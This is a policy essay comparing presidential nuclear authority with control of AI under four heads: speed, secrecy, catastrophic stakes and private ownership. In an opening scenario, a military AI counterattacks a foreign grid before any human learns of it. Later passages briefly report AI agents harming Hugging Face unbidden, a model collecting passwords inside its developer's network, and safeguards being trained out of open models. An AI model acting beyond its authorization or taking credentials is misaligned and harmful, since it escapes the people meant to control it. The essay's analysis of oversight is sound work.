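Rozenshtein imagines an attack that unfolds much faster. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the eastern seaboard's electrical grid. Within 30 milliseconds, an AI at US Cyber Command detects the probe and estimates a 99.7 percent probability that it is reconnaissance for a future attack. Less than a second later, the system considers monitoring the intruder, probing back and blocking it, but rejects all three. It finds that "pre-delegated protocols" permit a counterattack and releases malware. Three minutes after the probe, it has taken foreign air defences offline and destabilised the attacker's power grids.

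An officer learns of the completed operation at 3:51. The president hears about it over breakfast at 7:30, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN later that day.

Rozenshtein uses this scenario to argue that AI, combined with classification, will put national security decisions beyond the reach of Congress. But in the scenario, the president has no part in the decision either. If a response must come within seconds, the president has no time to decide, so rules that people wrote in advance determine the response.

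Whoever writes those rules then has the power. That could well be the president, who commands the armed forces and can keep the rules secret. But officials can spend months writing and testing the rules, so a lack of time is no reason to leave Congress out. Congress could decide which responses software may carry out alone, and require a report each time the software carries one out.

The scenario also overstates how much has to happen in seconds. The AI classifies the intrusion as reconnaissance for a future attack and rejects blocking it because a block would be temporary. But even a temporary block might last long enough to wake the president. A rule could therefore let software block intrusions immediately but require a human order before it attacks anyone. The case for an automatic counterattack would be stronger if the grid were about to fail and blocking could not save it.

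Eisenhower dealt with a similar problem through pre-delegation, authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. This left the decision in each specific case to officers, who still had to judge whether the conditions applied and could hesitate. In Rozenshtein's scenario, software determines whether the conditions apply and also selects the response.

Another difference is frequency. Eisenhower's orders covered a disaster that never came, whereas foreign hackers may probe American networks every day. Frequent use would give officials evidence about how well the rules work, which nobody had for the nuclear orders, but it would also give a bad rule many more chances to start a conflict. Such permissions probably need an expiry date, because the instruction for an automatic nuclear response stood for 11 years before Johnson cut it back.

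AI companies are starting to write their own advance rules. After the July attack, OpenAI said it was setting severity thresholds for when staff must contain a model and clarifying who may pause or terminate its activity. People still make the final decision under these rules, but they don't have to work out during an emergency who has the authority to make it.

The American policy that humans must decide on a nuclear launch also has some support in statute. According to AI Frontiers, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the agreement between Biden and Xi is not binding. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system that would pass launch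 authority downward if an attack cut off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that a strike endangering its nuclear command would trigger an automatic response. The Modern War Institute describes both and also cites Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, who complains that phrases such as "human in the loop" often leave unclear whether machines may assess the warning data. All these commitments concern nuclear weapons, so they would not prevent the counterattack in Rozenshtein's scenario.

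### Fast events and fast progress

In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI is advancing faster than Congress can act. He compares American lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an "amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre.

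Legislating earlier also has drawbacks. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the main risks would take, so detailed rules might have burdened companies and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and that the first government measures are at least a year behind. Amodei runs a company that these rules would govern, and he may overestimate how fast AI will advance. Even so, a law that takes three years to pass could easily be out of date by the time it takes effect.

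Missile attacks and cyberattacks happen so fast that someone or something has to respond before they are over. Amodei describes a situation in which each decision may allow weeks, but the facts behind the law keep changing quickly. Giving one person the power to decide in minutes doesn't help with that, because the president would need the same test results and incident reports as a legislature and would have less time to study them.

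Amodei's remedy is standing law, modelled on the regulation of aircraft:

- Outside testers would examine every model above a set amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.
- The government could block a model's release if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

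Legislators would set up this system once, and regulators could then act within weeks without a new statute for each model.

AI progress may become so fast that gradual change turns into a series of emergencies. If AI systems improve their successors with little human help, a dangerous capability could appear between one review and the next. Even then, a president might receive no clear signal, comparable to a missile warning, that a quick decision was needed. The Modern War Institute contrasts superintelligence with the first Soviet nuclear test, which American and British aircraft detected by catching radioactive particles in paper filters. It expects governments to have no comparable way to tell when a rival has reached superintelligence, and to recognise the change only gradually.

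Fast progress could still strengthen the presidency if legislators, fearing that a detailed law will soon be obsolete, write a vague one and let the executive fill in the rest. Amodei's proposal partly guards against this, because it would allow a release to be blocked only over the four named risks and calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

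## Secrecy: state classification, company secrets and opaque models

A legislature with months to decide can still lose control of a subject if it can't get the facts. Congress partly caused this problem for itself with nuclear weapons by writing the law that put most technical knowledge about them under executive control.

### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have removed from the category. Under ordinary classification, an official first has to decide that a piece of government information should be secret. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, so lawyers call it "born classified" or "born secret".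 Even a weapon design that a physicist worked out at home would be a state secret. As Goodale explained in *‘Born Classified’* (1979), the government does not have to show that anyone classified the information or that it leaked from a government office.

Secrecy strengthened the executive because its officials decide what to release and who gets a security clearance, and therefore whose opinion counts as informed. This is how James Baker could dismiss Admiral Crowe's opinion before the Gulf War. Congress also has to get many of its facts from the branch it is supposed to oversee, as Rozenshtein notes. *Bomb Power and the Roots of Government Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2010) points out that no statute required the executive to notify Congress of intelligence operations abroad until 1974.

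The hardest test of the born-secret rule came in 1979, when The Progressive, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine asked officials to check the technical accuracy of the article, which was by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Officials found Restricted Data in it and offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors refused, the government sued, and Judge Robert Warren blocked publication.

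The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. The government replied that public facts can become dangerous once someone selects and combines them. Warren, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), largely sided with the government, concluding that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in the public record. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a group of talented scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and get the weapon sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing a magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", which no later court could correct.

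Warren's opinion is weakest where he sees no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that the secrecy system did not work, and the details were his evidence. If a critic may claim that outsiders can work out a secret but may not show how, readers have to choose between his word and that of the secretaries of state and defence, who both warned the court against publication. Warren also offered the parties mediation by a panel of scientists, media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, but even these mediators would have needed clearances.

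A later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), records that the defendants asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already public. The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. In the meantime, other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and The Progressive printed the article in November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

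The case offers mixed guidance for AI. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case partly because Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear data. No such statute covers AI. But he also wrote that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the statute. Government lawyers could quote that against an AI paper they considered equally dangerous, though one trial judge's opinion in a case the government abandoned is a weak precedent. Warren also relayed a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that other technologies would raise the same conflict. Its example was recombinant DNA research, which might reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish while raising policy questions that badly needed public discussion.

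### Who gains from each kind of secrecy

Much of what outsiders cannot find out about AI is information that the government classifies or withholds, or that companies treat as a trade secret. Some of it is unknown because nobody fully understands how the models work.

Government secrecy already affects how the United States reviews new models. In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which led to a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models before release. By early August the White House had announced that the framework was finished, but it would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy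 sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who may read it.

Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, defends the secrecy. The framework asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The columnist thinks the real use of this is to give the government a head start on new hacking capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also thinks there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. This is a reasonable case for withholding test results that would help an attacker, but not for keeping Congress and smaller developers from knowing which models the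 rules cover. The secrecy currently favours the president and, to a lesser degree, the large companies that have read the rules.

Trade secrecy helps the companies, sometimes to the president's disadvantage. In 1945 the government ran the bomb project and held the facts about it. Now a developer may be the only one who knows that its model has misbehaved, as Australia discovered after the Medicare breach. Companies also have some say over what outside evaluators publish. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters investigation, reports that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, and that OpenAI usually removes confidential information. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack, although the researchers said their main conclusions remained. Such disputes are hard to avoid because the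 details a company wants to keep from competitors are often the ones that reveal a risk.

A president can benefit from company secrecy if developers confide in the White House but not in Congress. This depends on the developers' cooperation, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission needed no such cooperation to learn what was in its own laboratories.

The opacity of the models does not by itself favour anyone. Developers can read every number in a model's weights and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. A president can declassify a document or order a contractor to hand over its records, but he can't get an explanation that nobody has. If his agencies rely on such models, he may find it harder to tell whether the agencies are carrying out his policies.

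### The double black box

A model's opacity is more useful to the executive when the programme using it is classified. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this combination the "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes Defense Department software that searches thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and, ultimately, possible targets.

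Suppose this software marks a truck as hostile and the resulting strike kills civilians. Classification keeps the footage from the public and most of Congress. A legislator who sees it must still find out whether the model misread the images, its training data was poor, or an officer ignored a warning. Officials may not know either. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, adds that legislators may not even learn that AI played a part in an intelligence report or a weapon's failure, and so would have no reason to investigate it. Government lawyers face a similar problem when a contractor has trained the model and they can't trace the data.

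Neither Congress nor the executive can see inside the model, but the executive can test it, replace it, question the supplier and choose which successes to make public. Classification therefore gives the executive an advantage over Congress. The president himself may gain less than his agencies do, because he also depends on what officials tell him about systems they only partly understand.

Rozenshtein's conclusion that this defeats congressional oversight is too strong. Patel points out that Congress has required the executive to review important opinions of the secret foreign intelligence surveillance court for release, and the public has learned from them how some surveillance programmes work. But she doubts that Congress can simply copy its reporting rules for covert action, as Deeks proposes, because those rules assume separate, reportable events, while a battlefield AI system may run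 continuously. She also relays Deeks's worry that members of both parties see AI as essential to beating China and may not want to ask hard questions, a problem that more access to secret files would not solve.

Deeks hopes that technology companies, among others, can restrain the executive, because they know the systems and the government needs their help. Patel thinks this is unlikely, since the companies have been pushing the government to adopt AI for national security. Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses is some evidence for Deeks's view, though the Department of War's response may discourage other companies from doing the same.

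### Whether the government could classify AI research

In June 2026 CIA Director John Ratcliffe said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"*. But the president would probably need a new statute to treat AI research like nuclear research. He can classify work that companies do for the government, but ordinary classification doesn't cover what a private company discovers with its own money.

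Congress would also have to decide what the statute covered. If the statute copied the definition of Restricted Data and made secret all data on the "design, manufacture or utilization" of AI models, it would outlaw much of the ordinary conversation in the software industry. A narrower law might cover only the training methods behind the most capable models. The government would still have trouble keeping those methods secret, because they can get out in several ways.

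Researchers have already published a great deal about how to build advanced AI models, and the government cannot take that back. It could more easily stop future papers, but The Progressive case suggests how much a determined outsider can reconstruct from the public record. Voluntary restraint has a poor record too. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success, according to a study by Katja Grace that Hatz reviews.

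An engineer who moves to a competitor can remember which methods worked without taking any documents. At OpenAI, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and he has pleaded not guilty. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

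Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one, which lets a developer acquire some of the better model's abilities without repeating all the work. Anthropic has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek used its Claude model in this way, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which relays a Vox report. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because the answers are what the company sells. Companies can watch for suspicious customers, but classifying the research behind a model would not stop this.

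Spies and hackers can also steal a company's methods without stealing its models' weights. Lebanon24 reports that a start-up founded by former government employees got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in less than 12 hours. A former OpenAI researcher said messages there could reveal how the company trains its models.

Nuclear secrets could leak in most of these ways too, but they were easier to protect because the government employed or supervised most of the people who knew them, and because the bomb was not a commercial product with millions of customers.

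By the end of November 2026, public proposals focused on protecting AI companies from spies. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The advocacy group Humans First wants closer scrutiny of foreign nationals who work at AI companies, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The committees' announced tasks did not include classifying research.

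Rules based on nationality can cut off people they don't target. In June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company had to disable both for everyone, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

### Soviet spies and guarded weights

In work that Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the Manhattan Project as evidence against relying on secrecy. He documents how Soviet spies defeated the project's security. He expects that even an AI project guarded as well as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas at a similar rate, and that rivals would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans to postpone AI safety work until just before someone builds a very powerful system, because the leader would have almost no time to spare.

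We can't infer from one wartime project how fast an AI project would leak. Ord's evidence is also about how long a lead lasts, so it doesn't show that secrecy is worthless. Warren made the opposite point in 1979. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and he thought even a delay could matter enormously. But secrecy was only one reason for the delay, because the weapon also required a great deal of industry, as Warren himself had stressed.

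Soviet spies learned a great deal about the bomb while most members of Congress did not know they were paying for it. This matters for the presidency because a secret project can stay hidden from the legislature even when a foreign rival has learned about it.

Zaidi and Dafoe, whose warning about secrecy and deliberation Hatz relays, also argue that secrecy undermines the trust countries need to cooperate, and that it was one reason support for the Baruch Plan eroded. Deeks supports the warning about deliberation in a Just Security essay, where she writes that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink in government agencies. If they are right, a president who shares the facts with only a few advisers may gain power but make worse decisions.

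People who want more secrecy can reply that Ord's evidence is about ideas, whereas weights are files. A company can limit who has access to them, encrypt them and watch for unusually large transfers. It may also need to protect each file for only a year or two, until better models make it less valuable. Even a serious security failure does not necessarily expose the weights. Lebanon24 reports that OpenAI has said it has no indication that the engineer accused of planting the recorder improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data.

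The reply is partly right, but weights are harder to guard than warheads. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Developers also have to keep them on machines that serve customers. The Hugging Face attack showed that a model can itself collect passwords from inside its developer's network. A rival that has enough compute and has learned the training methods may not need to steal the weights.

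Companies have mixed incentives to protect their secrets. The Indian Express reports that some OpenAI employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security, though in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. Companies are also hiring their own spy-catchers, a job that government officers did for General Groves on the Manhattan Project. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* notes that a former director of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board and that a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic.

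Guarding a model's weights requires much less secrecy than guarding ideas. A congressional committee can know what a model does, what it cost and which agencies use it without having a copy of the weights. The president gains little power if companies guard the weights themselves. He would gain more if federal officers took over, because they could keep anyone they distrusted from working at a private laboratory by refusing them a clearance.

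## Catastrophic stakes and the case for a single decider

Controlling the facts about a dangerous technology does not justify a president deciding alone what to do with it. Defenders of sole authority over nuclear weapons cite the stakes as well as speed. They argue that because a mistake could kill millions of people, one accountable person must make the decision. The need for a single decider doesn't follow automatically from the stakes, because people usually consult more widely when more is at stake.

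### Why one person

The case for a single decider begins with civilian control. An officer who fired a nuclear weapon without orders might start a war that destroyed his own country, so the decision cannot belong to the armed forces. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* describes presidential authority as the American answer to this problem. In his Senate committee testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) places that authority within what he calls the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be usable when the president orders it, or an enemy may be tempted to strike first, and they must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one often hurt the other. If more officers have permission to launch, an enemy can't disarm the country by killing the president, but a confused officer is more likely to start a war.

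Defenders also want responsibility to be clear. Green (2017), in *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that only the president has a mandate from the whole country, whereas generals have none and congressional leaders win only regional elections. His technical objection to shared authority is stronger. Anyone whose approval the president needed would have to have secure communications and a line of successors, and an enemy could paralyse the arsenal by cutting off just one of these people. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, similarly argues that if Congress might not approve a launch in time, adversaries would doubt that the United States was ready to fight.

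Most of these reasons do not require a single decider. Civilian control would survive if the president needed the signature of a second elected official, such as the Speaker of the House. Responsibility would also remain clear, because voters would know who had asked for the signature and who had given it. Electoral accountability is weakest in the worst case, since a president who wrongly starts a full-scale nuclear war may leave no functioning country to hold an election. Only the danger of losing the ability to retaliate supports a single decider, and that danger depends as much on the time available to decide as on the stakes.

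Van Buuren (2025), in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, works out when this last reason holds. A country needs a single decider only if it must be able to retaliate, if it must do so before the enemy's missiles land, and if no legitimate authority could give the order afterwards. Any of these conditions can fail. A country with missile submarines could retaliate days or weeks later, and India has chosen delayed retaliation, which would give it time to reassemble its leadership. But nobody can be certain what deters an enemy, and a mistake could be catastrophic, so governments have an incentive to choose the fastest arrangement anyway. This incentive is probably the real link between catastrophic stakes and sole authority.

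The case for a single decider is much weaker for a first strike. Van Buuren cites a 1985 American estimate that the United States would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. According to the Arms Control Association, most experts would let the president retaliate alone but would restrict first use. One proposal would require the president, the vice president and the Speaker to agree to it. Green replies that a first strike can be urgent too, for instance if it were the only way to destroy North Korean weapons before launch. Whitlark worries that Congress is now so partisan that it might refuse to authorise a launch even with unlimited time. Partisanship would be a bad reason to refuse, but legislators might also refuse because the strike was a bad idea.

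### Scarry's argument for wider consent

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, draws the opposite conclusion from the same stakes. In her 2014 book *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, she calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number (Harvard Magazine, *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, 2014). In *The floor of the world* (2014), an excerpt from the book, she concludes that these weapons have effectively made the president an elected monarch.

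Scarry had set out the reasoning in 1991, in *War and the Social Contract*. She argues that a society founded on consent needs more explicit consent than usual when it resorts to force, or it starts to become a society founded on force. War also endangers its citizens' lives and the country's existence. She quotes Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century Supreme Court justice, who thought it should be "difficult in a republic to declare war; but not to make peace".

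In her account, the American system had two brakes on war. Congress had to declare it, so someone had to persuade hundreds of legislators in public. Then soldiers had to fight it, and they could refuse. Harvard Magazine relays her examples, including the 250,000 soldiers who deserted the Confederate army and the British troops whose resistance stopped Winston Churchill from sending them into Russia after the First World War. Presidents fought in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration, but they still needed soldiers, so the second brake remained. Neither brake applies to a nuclear launch, which needs only a few crews.

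*Bomb Control*, a review of Scarry's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objects that free societies have not always sought wider consent when their survival was at stake, since the Roman Republic allowed a constitutional dictator during emergencies. This is a fair criticism of her history, but a Roman dictatorship was supposed to end with the emergency, whereas the president's nuclear authority is permanent because an attack could come at any time. The reviewer also notes that taking land-based missiles off high alert would give the president hours or days to consult others, since the submarines could still retaliate. If so, part of the problem is how the United States operates its weapons. Scarry thinks the problem is the weapons themselves and wants every country to give them up.

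Green complains that almost none of the people calling for limits in 2017 had raised similar concerns under Barack Obama. That complaint doesn't apply to Scarry, who made her case decades before Trump took office. Scarry (2017), in *In the United States, Just 1 Person Has the Power to Kill*, calls giving one person the power to launch catastrophic "even in the hands of the best of men". Her argument is most convincing against first use, when the president chooses to start the killing and has time to consult others, but it is much weaker once an enemy has launched.

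### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and US presidents have held sole authority for nearly all of that time, apart from the permissions Eisenhower and his successors gave to commanders.

If there were a constant 5 percent chance each year that a president with sole authority would order a nuclear attack, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be less than 2 percent, so the real risk has probably been lower. But if the annual chance were 1 percent, the chance of getting through 81 years would be about 44 percent. The record therefore doesn't show whether sole authority is very safe or would more likely than not lead to a nuclear attack within a century.

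It also does not show that sole authority deserves the credit. The United States has had no comparable period of shared authority, and other countries offer little contrast. According to van Buuren, the executive makes the decision in every nuclear-armed state for which information is available. Other possible explanations are fear of retaliation and the nuclear taboo, which Dumbacher describes as a stigma so strong that leaders do not feel free to use the weapons. Luck may also have helped. Feaver told the Senate committee that there had been "far too many close calls".

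Presidents have mostly shown restraint. In *A Sobering Duty*, a study of each president's experience with nuclear command, Kos found that most were horrified by the war plans they inherited and tried to avoid using the weapons, though they did not always take their advisers' advice. This is some evidence for trusting elected civilians. But Harvard Magazine lists nine occasions on which Eisenhower, Kennedy, Johnson or Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war, and Scarry says the public typically learned of such episodes 30 or 40 years later. We don't know whether a second decider would have made any of these episodes safer.

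Some of the credit may belong to informal checks. Whitlark recounts that near the end of Nixon's presidency, a senator and the secretaries of defence and state stepped in to make sure he did not order an attack hastily, though their legal authority to do so was doubtful. The Washington Times (2017) quotes Feaver's view that a president who wanted to strike without an imminent threat would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow him down. If he is right, the safety of sole authority depends partly on the president needing other people's cooperation.

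### What Hiroshima settled

Truman took control of the bomb four days after the world learned what it did to a city. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki and point out that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Hiroshima also ended any serious expert dispute about whether the bomb could kill on a vast scale. But governments failed to agree on a remedy, and scientists recognised only decades later the danger of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests.

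AI experts have no such event to refer to, and they disagree about the risks. In 2023, leading machine-learning scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Klyman and Piliero quote Elon Musk's claim that AI is a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* calls the comparison with nuclear war misleadingly simple and emphasises existing harms, such as disinformation and polarisation. Hatz found that researchers who compare the two technologies repeatedly list the lack of consensus about AI's risks among the main differences.

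The statement shows that many people who build AI take the danger seriously, but not how likely they think a disaster is or whom they would put in charge. A president who claimed sole power over AI because it might kill everyone would be relying on a disputed forecast, and which forecast he got could depend on which advisers he chose. Even agreement about the danger would not settle who should decide. Hardly anyone doubts how destructive nuclear weapons are, yet in a poll Dumbacher cites, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over them.

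A nuclear explosion is also unlikely unless someone orders it, so controlling the order controls most of the danger. This is partly due to engineering. Feaver describes sensors that prevent a warhead from exploding unless it goes through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and altitude changes of an intended attack. AI, however, can do harm that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser quoted by Klyman and Piliero, wants an AI equivalent of the coded locks on nuclear weapons. But a warhead can do its main job of deterrence while locked, whereas an AI model is useful only when it is running.

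A nuclear crisis also ends, even though the weapons remain, but the danger from an AI model may last as long as anyone has a copy. Klyman and Piliero note that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. If a president's special powers lasted as long as the danger, they might never expire.

### A cyberweapon and a training run

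Suppose the armed forces have an AI system that can break into a foreign country's power grid and shut it down, and the president must decide whether to use it. The nuclear model fits this case fairly well. The government has the weapon, and nothing happens unless someone orders the attack. Civilian control matters because a mistaken attack could start a war, and it would be clear who was responsible. Scarry's worry also applies because the attack would not need an army that could refuse to fight.

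Speed is a reason for the president to decide alone only in some cases, such as when an enemy is about to fire missiles that the AI might disable. A president who wants to start a war by causing a blackout has time to consult legislators. Deterrence is also a weaker reason for sole authority over AI than over nuclear weapons. Everyone knows that American nuclear weapons exist, but a cyberweapon often exploits flaws that the target would fix if it knew about them, so it is hard to deter an enemy with one.

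Now suppose a company wants to train a model much more capable than its existing ones, and the president must decide whether to allow it. The dangerous act, if there is one, is development itself rather than an attack, and the company will go ahead unless someone stops it.

If only the president can order a nuclear attack, no missiles are launched while he hesitates, but if only he can stop an AI training run, his hesitation lets the run continue.

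Suppose three officials, including the president, would each independently recognise a dangerous run half the time. If only the president can stop a run, half of the dangerous ones go ahead. If any of the three can stop it, one in eight goes ahead. If all three must agree to stop it, seven in eight go ahead. Real officials would read the same test reports and make some of the same mistakes, so letting a second or third person stop a run would help less than this. It would also stop more harmless runs, and their benefits would be lost. A model that might help a terrorist make a neurotoxin could also help scientists develop new drugs.

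Story's rule about war suggests that starting something dangerous with AI should require wide agreement and stopping it should be easy. But Scarry wants obstacles only to injury, and training a model doesn't injure anyone by itself. Her principle would apply only if a training run carried a serious risk, and experts disagree about whether it does.

Responsibility is harder to assign too. A nuclear order has visible results within an hour or so, while a model might cause harm years after its training, under another president, and after customers had used it in ways nobody foresaw. Voters would have trouble knowing whom to blame, so Green's case for a nationally elected decider is much weaker for AI. Feaver says the best nuclear reforms would give the president and his advisers more time to deliberate, which they already have for most training runs.

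### Gradual and sudden harm

Some AI harms may not come from a single decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war, because it expects disruption to spread through society in complex and uncertain ways. If AI-generated falsehoods eroded trust in elections over ten years, the damage would come from millions of separate uses, with no single order for a president to give or withhold.

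People who worry about catastrophe can reply that some AI risks are sudden. An attack on a power grid or the release of a neurotoxin could kill many people in a day. A nuclear winter would also begin suddenly, and one person's order could set off the gradual harm that follows. Scarry cites research by the scientist Alan Robock suggesting that the use of 0.03 percent of the world's nuclear blast power would kill 20 million people on the first afternoon and a billion within months.

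The reply is right that AI harm can be sudden, but the events that lead to it can still unfold slowly. The president could only respond by the day of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Before then, a company would have planned and trained the model, probably over months, which leaves time for wide consultation.

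## Government monopoly of the bomb and private ownership of AI

A dangerous AI model is planned and trained inside a private company. In the early years of American nuclear technology, by contrast, Congress made the federal government the owner of nearly everything needed to build a bomb.

### What the 1946 and 1954 Acts kept for the state

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission title to all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. The Commission also owned every plant that could produce such material, apart from research facilities too small to yield enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. No one could make, acquire or transfer an atomic weapon without its permission. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the mined ore.

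Congress was almost as strict about inventions. It revoked all patents that were useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, barred new ones, and promised compensation to owners who lost patents. If a patent covered some other use of atomic energy, the Commission could make the owner license it to others for a reasonable fee.

Nuclear weapons remained a government monopoly, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies get licences to build and own nuclear reactors. It also let them patent inventions, unless these were useful only in weapons. The government still owned the enriched uranium and plutonium that licensed companies used, until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

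| | Nuclear, from 1946 | Nuclear, from 1954 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key input | Government owns all fissionable material | Government owns it, licensed companies may use it | Companies own or rent most of the chips |
| Plants | Government owns all but small research facilities | Licensed companies may own reactors | Companies own or rent most of the data centres |
| Product | Government owns the weapons | Government owns the weapons, companies sell electricity | Companies own the models and sell access, or publish the weights |
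| Inventions | No patents on weapons or on making their material | No patents on weapons | Companies patent their methods, publish them or keep them secret |

In 1950, a president who wanted more bombs could direct a commission that already owned the plants. To use AI for a new purpose, a president today has to negotiate terms with a company, switch to another, or have an agency run an open-weight model itself. The researchers who know how to build the best models also work for the companies, not the government.

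### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not consider these limits a security risk at the time and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

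In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

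A promise to obey the law did not settle the matter because existing law leaves a gap in privacy protection. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that the government can already obtain much of the data Americans share with banks, phone carriers and email providers without a warrant, but lacks the staff to read it all. He estimates that an AI model could look at one frame every ten seconds from each of the country's 100 million surveillance cameras for about $30 billion a year. He expects the price to fall tenfold annually, though that forecast is a rough extrapolation.

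On 24 February 2026, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with any federal agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on production for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential.

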